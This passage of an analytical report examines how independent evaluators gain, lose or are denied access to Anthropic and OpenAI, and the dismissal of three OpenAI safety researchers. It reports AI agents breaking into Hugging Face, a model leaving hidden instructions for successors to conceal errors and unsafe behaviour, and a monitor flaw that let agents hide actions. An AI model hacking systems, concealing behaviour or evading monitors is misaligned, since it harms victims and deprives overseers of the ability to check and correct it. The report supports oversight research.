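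Five months later Anthropic gave METR more access than any other evaluator, which suggests it wasn't looking for a flattering reviewer. But a company can fix a badly supported argument by collecting more evidence, and can even gain credibility by accepting the criticism. Anthropic would find it much harder to tolerate a finding that forced it to withdraw a profitable model, and METR's record is little evidence of how Anthropic would treat an evaluator after that.

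METR's financial independence from Anthropic also helps. According to METR's *Featured Research*, it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, and in August 2026 it reported about $71 million in funding commitments from the previous six months. Anthropic could not bankrupt it by cancelling a contract. Companies including Anthropic do give METR access and free tokens, the units of text by which developers measure and charge for model use. METR could pay for the tokens itself, but it still relies on Anthropic for this part of its work because only Anthropic can let METR's researchers work inside the company.

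Relying on developers for access can affect even careful evaluators. After investigating the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, METR and Redwood Research stood by their findings but acknowledged that worry about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had shaped their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. They deserve credit for admitting this, and their reasoning was respectable, because a harsh report that ends all future access could leave the public knowing less. An evaluator with a legal right of entry would not have had to weigh the risk of losing access.

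### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares the placement to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The comparison fits the daily work fairly well, because someone in the building can read working papers as well as the finished report and ask follow-up questions the same day.

The comparison with bank examiners is a poor match for how AI developers choose outside researchers, because a regulator assigns the examiners and the bank has to let them in and hand over what they need. An American bank has some influence over who supervises it, since it can choose between a national and a state charter, but it can't send an examiner home for writing a harsh report. Anthropic could end METR's placement over a harsh report or for no reason. Boero reports that Anthropic itself calls the comparison imperfect.

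Banking also shows that examiners can sometimes stay independent of the companies that pay them. National banks in the United States pay fees that fund their regulator, but this gives them little power over it because the fees are compulsory. METR takes no fee from Anthropic, but it is in a weaker position than the regulator because Anthropic can choose whether to give it access. METR also has no power to order changes, but it can publish its findings, whereas bank examiners' findings mostly stay confidential.

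Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects to the comparison with bank examiners because METR's team is too small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he told Global Security Mag. Large banks have teams of resident examiners who rotate, and supervisors have decades of experience with the process. Krell expects METR's six to spend most of their time keeping up with internal risk reviews, training documentation, incident reports and test results. He still thinks the placement is better than none, but calls it a pilot and wants the number of evaluators to grow as models become more capable. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was more enthusiastic in the same article, and noted that companies rarely volunteer for this kind of scrutiny.

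A small team also has less freedom in practice to choose its questions than its terms allow. The six have too much to read, so they will rely on Anthropic's staff to tell them which documents and systems matter. Most of that advice will be honest and useful, but METR could miss a problem that no employee has noticed or wants to mention, even if it is documented in files METR is allowed to read. It would help if METR closely read even 20 randomly chosen internal incident reports a month, because part of its attention would then go to cases that nobody at Anthropic had recommended.

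### Accenture, evaluator and business partner

Accenture has a more direct conflict of interest. It helps businesses and governments adopt AI, and it already runs a joint business group with Anthropic under a partnership announced in December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* discusses this alongside an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued against significant commercial ties of this kind.

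Suppose Faculty found that Claude's agents leaked confidential data in one of every 1,000 long tasks. Publishing the figure might put off companies that Faculty's parent company, Accenture, hopes to help adopt Claude. Faculty's evaluators could well publish it anyway, and its chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that independence and transparency are critical. But Accenture would lose business if they did, whereas METR would lose none by publishing the same figure.

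Anthropic also funds Accenture's work directly, while it has discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. This candour is welcome, but Anthropic still pays Accenture. Accenture is so large that it probably does not depend on Anthropic's fees, so it could meet the criterion of financial independence. Their joint business is a separate problem, because Accenture may want Anthropic's products to sell well even if it does not depend on those sales. Companies similarly pay their own financial auditors, so US law bars auditors from selling a range of consulting services to the listed companies they audit.

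There is still a reasonable case for Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year each. METR's $71 million has to cover all its work. If six people are too few, someone has to train and employ many more, and a big consulting company can do this quickly. Anthropic also values Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI, which a research nonprofit may lack.

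The conflict matters less for tests that others can repeat. Faculty could run a standard set of 10,000 attacks on a safeguard, and another evaluator could repeat them and compare the results. A judgment on whether Anthropic rushed a release is much harder to repeat, so an evaluator with no sales to protect would be a better choice for that task. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, argues that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

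Hugging Face may also become an evaluator. In mid-October, Anthropic said that talks between the two companies were at an early stage, and it had apparently not announced an agreement by late November. Hugging Face has extensive technical experience and, after the July break-in, first-hand knowledge of what AI agents can do to a victim. It also hosts open models that compete with Claude, so its commercial interest could be opposed to Accenture's. If evaluators with different interests had similar access, it would be harder for any one of them to leave out a subject unnoticed.

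### What METR has published since

METR published three assessments of Anthropic in the three weeks after the announcement. Two reviewed chapters in the August risk report, one on misalignment in high-stakes settings and the other on automated research. METR had been writing such reviews since 2025, and they start from a text and an argument that Anthropic has supplied.

The third was different. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up AI research at the company. METR had its own interest in the subject well before the placement. When it announced its funding in August, before Amodei's pledge, it listed tracking recursive self-improvement (AI systems helping to build better AI systems) among the projects the money would support. The subject is also inconvenient for Anthropic, since evidence of rapid acceleration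 could strengthen demands to slow the company down. METR therefore seems to have been free to choose its subject.

METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, including for people worried about a race between companies. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

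Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in this assessment. That sounds much broader than the "narrowly defined" redactions in the October announcement, which UA.News lists as customers' data, privileged information and model architecture. The assessment may have had separate terms, or Anthropic may understand the narrow limits as protecting METR's findings more than the evidence behind them. Either way, readers can learn METR's conclusions but cannot check much of the reasoning.

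The missing evidence matters especially here because, according to METR, much of it had several plausible interpretations. If Anthropic's researchers were finishing twice as many experiments a month as a year earlier, for example, the cause could be better AI, more staff or more computing power, and an outside economist would need the underlying figures to judge between them. Redaction on this scale could also influence which questions evaluators pick next. A team of six that expects most of its evidence on one subject to be redacted may reasonably spend the following months on another, where it can show readers what it found.

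## OpenAI's four embedded assessors

On September 12, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman matched Anthropic's pledge by promising independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announced pilots with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. At least three of them will study questions whose answers could be bad for OpenAI. But all four will have much less access than an employee has, and OpenAI decides most of what they see.

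### Two visits in the summer

OpenAI had hosted outside researchers for similar work before. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it let two METR employees and one researcher from Redwood Research investigate on site. Mother Jones reports that the three had only two days at first, and that OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. OpenAI deserves credit for letting them investigate an inconvenient question while the incident was still embarrassing.

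The three investigators had six days, which allowed at most 18 person-days of work. They had far more material than they could read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, although they thought the agents had much worse judgment than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote afterwards that the agents' summaries were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

The other visit began on July 21 and lasted three weeks. METR and Redwood Research each sent one person to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site and gave them devices that never left the building. The two assessors found several new vulnerabilities, including one that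 agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. The evaluators had agreed to let OpenAI redact sensitive information and not to disclose the redactions. OpenAI says it has since fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes.

### What OpenAI asked for in September

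Between Altman's pledge and the pilots, OpenAI published a list of what it wanted outside assessors to examine. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) explains two terms from the list. A safety claim is a specific statement about a model that can be tested against evidence, such as "the monitor flags 95 per cent of attempts to copy the model's weights". A safety case combines such claims into an argument that OpenAI is managing the risks of some activity well enough, and must state its assumptions and the remaining risk.

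OpenAI wanted assessors to judge whether the evidence in its safety cases holds up and whether its training methods reward deception. It also wanted them to test safeguards against jailbreaks and under realistic operating conditions, and to check whether the team responsible followed the conditions in a safety case. For example, if a safety case allowed OpenAI to use a model internally as long as a person reviewed every serious alert within a day, an assessor would need to find out how long the reviews took.

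### Apollo Research: four claims about subversion

Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives the goal as finding out whether models try to subvert alignment or controls, either their own or their successors'. For example, a model could behave well only while it thinks someone is testing it. There is some evidence for this concern. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* cites OpenAI's finding that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

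The team will test four claims:

- training did not give models an incentive to subvert oversight;
- strong tests do not bring out subversion;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

Apollo plans one report on training and another on the remaining three claims. Apollo seems to have chosen the subject as much as OpenAI did. It specialises in studying scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend, and had already worked with OpenAI to test a type of training meant to prevent it. OpenAI mainly influences the scope of the work, because Apollo's access covers only the agreed claims and particular models and periods.

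Those boundaries matter because three of the four claims are that something does not happen. A single clear case would refute the claim about internal use, but no sample can prove it. Suppose Apollo reads 3,000 randomly chosen transcripts from the agreed period and finds no attempt at subversion. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, there could still be up to about 1,000 attempts in every million transcripts, and Apollo would have learned nothing about the months before the period began. A favourable report from this pilot will therefore be weaker evidence than an unfavourable one.

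OpenAI may withhold information because sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it looks bad. This is a good rule, but Apollo will find it hard to tell whether OpenAI is following the rule, because Apollo can't judge the reasons for withholding a file without reading it.

Seven weeks earlier, Apollo Research had argued that meaningful outside testing requires access equivalent to an employee's, but it then accepted what it calls "scoped rules of access". This was probably sensible, since holding out could have left it with no access, though an organisation that needed the access less might have negotiated more. Apollo also secured the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work in public, and it calls the pilot a first step towards broader access.

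### METR: one training run

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can sample checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), transcripts of the model's attempts at tasks, and monitoring records. Within that run and the agreed access, METR sets its own priorities and chooses which searches and experiments to try next. The fullest account of these terms is in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, which quotes OpenAI's announcement at length.

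In October METR had proposed a larger alignment assessment that would broadly survey misalignment, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the agreed scope is "less expansive". According to thezvi, METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents and used the Hugging Face break-in as its example. Mother Jones describes the proposal as a way to understand the worst plausible outcomes of a developer's agents. It also quotes METR's view that independent experiments should ideally be run with "codebase and infrastructure access comparable to" that of an employee studying similar questions, including access to training code and the company's simulation tools.

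Because METR is studying only one training run, if it finds that the model cheats on 2 per cent of its tasks, readers will not know whether that is normal for OpenAI's models or peculiar to this run. A survey of ten runs could settle that. Losing the incident reviews probably matters more, because a reviewer starts from harm that has happened and traces who saw the warnings and what they did about them. METR could study every transcript in a training run without learning much about how OpenAI makes decisions.

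There is still a good case for starting with the largest run. It is an obvious place to look for new kinds of misbehaviour, and a small team can study one run thoroughly, which the Hugging Face investigators could not do with the material they had. Specifying "the largest run" also leaves OpenAI little room to pick one that makes it look good, unlike a vaguer phrase such as "a representative run".

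OpenAI's footnote is also useful because outsiders can rarely learn how the project a host accepted differs from the one the researcher wanted. OpenAI did not explain why it preferred the smaller project. The reason could be security, staff time, caution about a first attempt or reluctance to have METR examine incidents.

OpenAI and METR have also preliminarily agreed on a broader test of OpenAI's monitoring than the one in the summer, but they haven't settled its scope. METR could use it to check the summer's repairs.

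### Transluce: testing the tests

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine the tests OpenAI uses to look for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task). OpenAI runs these alignment evaluations on models after the main stage of training. If the tests are poor, good results on them mean little, so a critical report could cast doubt on OpenAI's assurances about several models.

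Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public account of the terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff will work with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning the models write before answering. They will also see selected alignment evaluations, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and safety-case documents. They can bring some of Transluce's own tools and tests.

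The word "selected" could matter a good deal, because OpenAI wants Transluce to examine the coverage of its tests as well as their quality. Suppose OpenAI has 50 tests and shows Transluce 15, none of which deals with manipulation. Transluce could not tell whether OpenAI neglects manipulation or covers it in the other 35. A list of all 50 titles would help, and providing it would be much less of a burden on OpenAI than giving access to every test.

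Transluce needs OpenAI's approval for the staff it sends, and OpenAI can screen them for security risks, confidentiality risks and conflicts of interest. Security checks are reasonable, but what counts as a conflict of interest is more open to argument. A Transluce employee with shares in a rival plainly has one, but a company might also claim that a former employee who has publicly criticised it does. Transluce could prevent some disputes by publishing how many people OpenAI rejected and the general reasons, without naming them.

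Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI. This is a significant omission because some of the most severe risks may arise during internal use, as Apollo Research has argued. The public will learn nothing directly from this pilot about how well OpenAI's tests work on those models, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings.

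OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow the pilot with a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. OpenAI has said the second assessment would include broader access and information on how test results inform its decisions to release models, which would bring Transluce much closer to studying OpenAI's conduct. But Transluce will write its first report before the terms of the second assessment are final. SecureBio is in a similar position at Anthropic.

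### Goodfire: help for OpenAI's own researchers

Goodfire, an interpretability company, will send researchers to study what happens inside OpenAI's models during training. They will use Goodfire's software to monitor training runs, find the causes of unwanted behaviour and improve alignment. OpenAI says the findings are mainly for its own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

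This work could easily make models safer. An assessor who promptly tells engineers that a model has begun to cheat may do more good than one who tells the public six months later. But the assessor is mostly helping with OpenAI's work rather than judging it, and thezvi compares the role to contract work. OpenAI would overstate how much independent assessment it has if it counted this work as a quarter of the total.

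thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. Still, it is awkward for Goodfire to assess a possible buyer, because its owners could one day make a fortune from a sale. OpenAI's protocols for the pilots cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, and a past offer of this size seems worth disclosing under any disclosure rule.

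### Who decides what in each pilot

The table draws on the assessors' announcements, press reports and OpenAI's own description. "Unknown" marks details that neither the companies nor the press have provided.

| Assessor | Who framed the question | Who approves the staff | Employees they may speak to | Who rules on more access | Who pays | What is left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Apollo's speciality, within limits agreed with OpenAI | Unknown | Those OpenAI authorises; Apollo can suggest names | Unknown; OpenAI may withhold information on three grounds | Unknown; OpenAI supplies computing | Other claims, models and periods |
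| METR | Both agreed on one training run; METR sets priorities within it | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | METR takes no fee for risk assessments | Other runs, internal incidents and the broad survey |
| Transluce | Both agreed on it; who proposed it is unknown | OpenAI | Researchers OpenAI has approved | OpenAI, with appeal to a board committee | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | Published results on internal-only models; for now, release decisions |
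| Goodfire | Unknown; the work mainly serves OpenAI's researchers | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Mother Jones reports that OpenAI approves each member of the research teams "in many cases", so Transluce is probably not the only assessor whose team members need approval. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, which may have influenced its harsher comments, but the terms it reports match the assessors' own accounts. The magazine also objects that OpenAI could set different terms for each assessor. Different questions require different access, but an assessor bargaining alone may not know what the others have obtained. OpenAI could publish the four agreements side by side, with sensitive details removed, which would also fill most of the gaps in the table.

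### The criticism and OpenAI's reply

Critics mostly accept that OpenAI chose credible assessors and useful subjects. Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI regulation, finds the METR project "extremely narrow" but considers the four collaborations a reasonable first step. Critics say the collaborations fall well short of what Altman promised, and three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed agree.

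One complaint is about the lists of approved employees. If someone not on Apollo's list approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that conversations with employees help evaluators find their blind spots. An engineer worried about a monitor may well keep quiet if the company will know that she raised the concern.

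Apollo also cannot publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that a monitor was switched off for two weeks in October. Apollo could report this if OpenAI confirmed it or if the logs showed a gap. Otherwise it could say only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, and how that limits its conclusions. The rule is useful because the engineer may be mistaken or repeating a rumour, but it makes Apollo's access to the logs much more important, and OpenAI controls that access too.

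Von Arx also pointed out that none of the assessors can read Slack, where OpenAI's staff message each other. Full access would expose many private and commercially sensitive conversations that have nothing to do with safety. The lack of access may not matter much for METR's study of a training run, because most of the evidence is in transcripts and monitoring records. It would matter far more to someone investigating whether managers ignored a warning, because the warning and the reply might exist only on Slack. OpenAI could give the assessors access to only the channels its safety teams use.

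The lack of access to Slack would be a bigger problem if any of the assessors were studying such a question. The most important criticism is that none of them is. thezvi argues that an embedded evaluator's main job is to check whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, and that none of the four pilots does this. OpenAI itself had asked for that kind of check in September. Transluce will see safety-case documents, but its task is to judge the tests.

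OpenAI has plausible reasons to put this off. An assessor can study a training run with files and computing power, but investigating conduct requires interviews, emails and staff willing to talk, which take longer to arrange. OpenAI also faces legal risk. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI the same week, alleging that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". A lawyer would be unlikely to encourage a client to invite a public report on broken commitments at such a time. But the lawsuit makes the question more important to the public.

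OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to people outside the approved lists, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said OpenAI is giving them deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Her description is accurate in that few outsiders have ever worked with an unreleased model's training records.

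The lack of an agreed standard is a fair reason to begin with short pilots, although Transluce will document its conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. It is a weaker reason for falling short of Altman's "employee-like access", because OpenAI already has a rough standard in what its own safety researchers can read and whom they can talk to. Anthropic had no agreed standard either, but it had given METR much broader access a month earlier. OpenAI's promise to deepen access is more persuasive, since it has already set out a larger second project with Transluce. The early-2027 assessment will be a good test of whether OpenAI keeps that promise.

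### Publishing refusals and appealing to the board

Transluce can ask for more access as it goes, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then report what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. That report would contain most of what belongs in a refusal log, a published record of the projects, people and access requests that a host declined, with its reasons. Such a log takes almost no effort to keep and makes an unreasonable refusal more embarrassing. It would also let outsiders check OpenAI's claim that access will deepen, by showing whether OpenAI grants Transluce in 2027 the access it refused in December.

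But the log will start too late to record the most important decisions. OpenAI had settled the subject and the general terms of access before Transluce's staff arrived, and requests that either side dropped while negotiating them may never appear in the log. METR's broader proposal is public only because METR published it and OpenAI mentioned it.

The log will also omit anything that Transluce doesn't think to request, or doesn't request because it expects OpenAI to refuse. Suppose Transluce makes 20 requests and OpenAI grants 19. OpenAI would look generous, but a bolder assessor might have made 40 requests and obtained the same 19. What OpenAI refused is therefore more informative than the approval rate. Readers may not always be able to see what was refused, because OpenAI can request the redaction of non-public information, which could include the description of a refused document. Transluce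 is at least allowed to say publicly if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, which is an improvement on the summer's monitoring test.

If Transluce disagrees with a decision on access or redactions, it can go first to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee. This oversight committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. If the earlier steps are not enough, Transluce can also take a concern directly to the committee. OpenAI's general protocols also cover dispute resolution, so the other assessors may have a similar route.

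Unlike the public, the committee will receive Transluce's findings without redactions. OpenAI cannot withhold a figure from its own board committee on the grounds that it is secret. If Transluce found that an important test failed on an unreleased model, the committee could press executives about it before release, while the public would not see the result. Executives who expect the committee to read the full report also have a reason to settle reasonable requests early.

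But the committee is part of OpenAI's governance, even if it is independent of the managers, and its members share responsibility for the company's reputation and legal position. They may judge a dispute fairly, but an outsider cannot check. Transluce mentions no deadline for an answer, and a two-week dispute would use up a third of a six-week pilot. An assessor may also hesitate to appeal against decisions by the executives with whom it is negotiating its next project. The appeal would be more useful if the committee had to answer within five working days and Transluce could publish the answer.

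## How critical projects are refused, narrowed or discouraged

METR published its larger proposal to OpenAI, but few researchers publish theirs. Rejected applicants have little to gain from criticising a company they may apply to again, and frontier developers do not publish lists of the projects they decline. Many unwelcome projects are never proposed to a host. If 100 researchers think of measuring how much a developer's monitoring misses, and 70 drop the idea before writing to anyone, a complete record of refusals would cover at most the other 30.

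The public record appears to contain no well-documented case in which a frontier developer turned down a named outsider's critical project and explained why. There is better evidence of milder obstacles, and of what happened to a few people who had already begun such projects.

### From a plain no to silence

An outright refusal at least tells a researcher where she stands. She can take her question to another company or complain in public.

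Narrowing is harder to complain about, because the researcher still gets a project. It happened in the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in and in METR's later pilot. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal report, describes disagreement within OpenAI about how much METR should see. OpenAI said that Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups away from its intellectual property. Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's main technical contact for the investigation, said he had warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry.

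A host can also put a question off until the answer matters less. The best example involves OpenAI's own staff. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter from members of Congress about two employees who warned executives months before the break-in that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the letter, which cites The New York Times, the executives defended the quick pace of testing as necessary to meet release dates.

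Some researchers lose access after they publish. In late 2023 the film artist Reid Southen showed that Midjourney, an image generator, could produce close copies of frames from well-known films. Midjourney banned him, then banned him again after he opened a new account and reported more results. Because he was a paying customer rather than a hosted researcher, the company only had to close his account to end his access.

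Researchers can censor themselves without any decision by the host. METR and Redwood Research admitted that worry about future access had affected how they drafted their report on the break-in. That admission is unusual, and a researcher who chose a safer topic for the same reason would leave even less evidence.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. They were employees, so OpenAI had not refused anyone's research proposal, but outside researchers depend on employees to explain the systems, find the records and argue for more access. Korbak did this for METR and was one of the two OpenAI researchers named as mentors in the smaller MATS stream.

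All three had campaigned to keep models' chains of thought readable. Monitors can check readable chains of thought, but newer model designs may do more reasoning without writing it down. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies should avoid such designs. Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a similar proposal in August. Balesni says he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI authorised him to discuss the subject.

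On September 1 The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. According to Hindustan Times, its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. A week later OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them.

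KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR report, gives both sides' explanations of the firings. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* adds the researchers' defence of their outside contacts. The table also draws on the Wall Street Journal's interviews.

| Point | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
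|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | Each broke rules on sensitive information more than once | Korbak was told it was how he communicated with METR; Balesni, that he spoke too much to outside safety groups |
| Leak of model designs | Suspected the three of passing designs to an outside researcher | They never shared confidential information outside the company |
| Signal | Not an approved channel, but not the only reason | Disappearing messages are ordinary security practice |
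| Wang and an executive's email | No objection to the access itself | OpenAI gave her repeated access as the reason; she had asked IT to remove it |
| Contact with outside groups | The misconduct went beyond it | Within their mandate and coordinated with board members and executives |

The two sides disagree about what Korbak and Balesni shared. Nobody disputes that Korbak's job included talking to METR, or that he and Balesni used Signal to talk to Greenblatt. Greenblatt denies that he was the source of any leak to The Information. The disappearing messages make it harder for OpenAI to prove a leak and for the researchers to prove there was none.

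Some evidence favours OpenAI. The designs of its models are among its most valuable secrets, and even Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from METR. Open criticism was also common at OpenAI. Korbak, Wang and Balesni mention in their letter to the company's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition for slower AI development. If signing had been enough to get someone fired, many more people would have lost their jobs. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes a post in which Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy to be allowed to say so.

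But these three combined criticism with close contact with outside investigators, which few of the other signatories can have done, so the petition doesn't settle much. OpenAI has also given no details that anyone could check. In Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct and did not link the dismissals to METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reprints a statement in which OpenAI refers to a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers' letter described, without saying what it was. All three researchers say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled.

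Companies often have good legal and personal reasons to keep such details private, so OpenAI's silence is weak evidence that it invented the charge. Still, outsiders have only OpenAI's word that the charge is true.

OpenAI had fired people over alleged leaks before, including Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in 2024 (Woo and Palazzolo, *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*). Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He also says OpenAI told him exactly which action led to his firing, as thezvi notes, so his colleagues could at least tell what to avoid.

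The effect on the remaining staff may matter more for hosted research than who is right. Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside groups. This account is second-hand and comes from someone with a grievance, but it is easy to believe. An engineer who is asked an awkward question by an assessor can't tell how risky it is to answer, and she can avoid the risk by saying she is too busy. Even if all three dismissals were fair, OpenAI's assessors could learn less because of them.

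The researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI could do this without discussing anyone's dismissal. It could specify which channels are approved, which subjects need permission, and whom employees should ask when they are unsure. Clear rules would also protect OpenAI's secrets, since some people leak by accident.

### What happened after the dismissals

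The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, or to give outside auditors much less access. OpenAI continued to work with METR, which was one of the four assessors in the November pilots. The fear about access has more support, because METR got a smaller project than it had proposed. However, no public evidence connects the smaller project to the dismissals, and OpenAI had been wary of METR's access since the summer.

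Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI on October 29 to ask what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified firing them. Constantin reports that they also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. The members set a deadline of November 13, but such a letter cannot compel an answer, and OpenAI had apparently published none by late November.

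No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the dismissals, and none of the three had publicly announced a lawsuit by then. California's case against OpenAI concerns the Hugging Face incident and the company's safety promises. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) does not mention the three researchers. The case could still reveal internal documents about how OpenAI treated staff who raised concerns, if the court allows the state to request them.

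### Facebook and the NYU Ad Observatory

An older dispute shows what can happen when a regulator comments on a company's stated reason. In 2020 Laura Edelson, Damon McCoy and colleagues at New York University released Ad Observer, a browser extension for studying political advertising on Facebook. Thousands of volunteers installed the extension, which copied the ads they saw and Facebook's explanation of why each ad had reached them. The NYU Ad Observatory published the data.

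Facebook's public library of political ads contained only those that advertisers had declared political or Facebook had recognised as political. The volunteers' data could reveal political ads that Facebook had missed. This made the project inconvenient for Facebook in the same way that a study of what a monitor fails to flag is inconvenient for the AI developer that runs it.

In October 2020 Facebook told the researchers to stop, because its terms forbid automated data collection. They continued, and on August 3, 2021, Facebook disabled their personal accounts and cut off their access to its research tools. It said the extension had collected information about people who had not consented. Facebook also said it had acted in line with the privacy programme required by its settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency.

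Facebook had reason to worry about privacy. A few years earlier, the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of Facebook users from an academic's app, and the FTC had since fined Facebook $5 billion over its privacy practices. But the people whose information Facebook was worried about included advertisers, whose names appear on their ads. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, had reviewed the extension's code and found that it did not collect users' personal posts or information about their friends.

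Two days after the ban, Samuel Levine, the acting head of the FTC's consumer-protection bureau, wrote to Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Levine said the settlement did not stop Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest, and said he hoped the company was not using privacy as a pretext for other aims. Facebook conceded that the settlement had not required the ban. But the letter did not order Facebook to restore the accounts.

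Edelson has said that the ban came hours after she and McCoy told Facebook they were studying misinformation about the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. The timing looks bad for Facebook, but the study cannot explain the whole dispute, because Facebook had first threatened action almost three months before the attack. The stronger evidence against Facebook is that it gave a legal reason for the ban, and the responsible agency rejected that reason within two days.

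### Testers without an invitation

Facebook relied on its terms of service, and AI developers can use theirs against people who test their models without an invitation. These terms commonly forbid attempts to defeat a model's safeguards. A researcher checking whether those safeguards work may send requests that look much like a criminal's, so an automatic system may suspend her account before anyone asks what she is doing. Losing access to the model can ruin her study halfway through.

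In March 2024 Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed two protections for researchers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer would promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and report flaws responsibly. A technical safe harbour would also protect their accounts. Developers cannot easily tell researchers from criminals, so the paper suggests that independent bodies such as universities vet the researchers, or that developers at least give suspended testers reasons and a fair appeal. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

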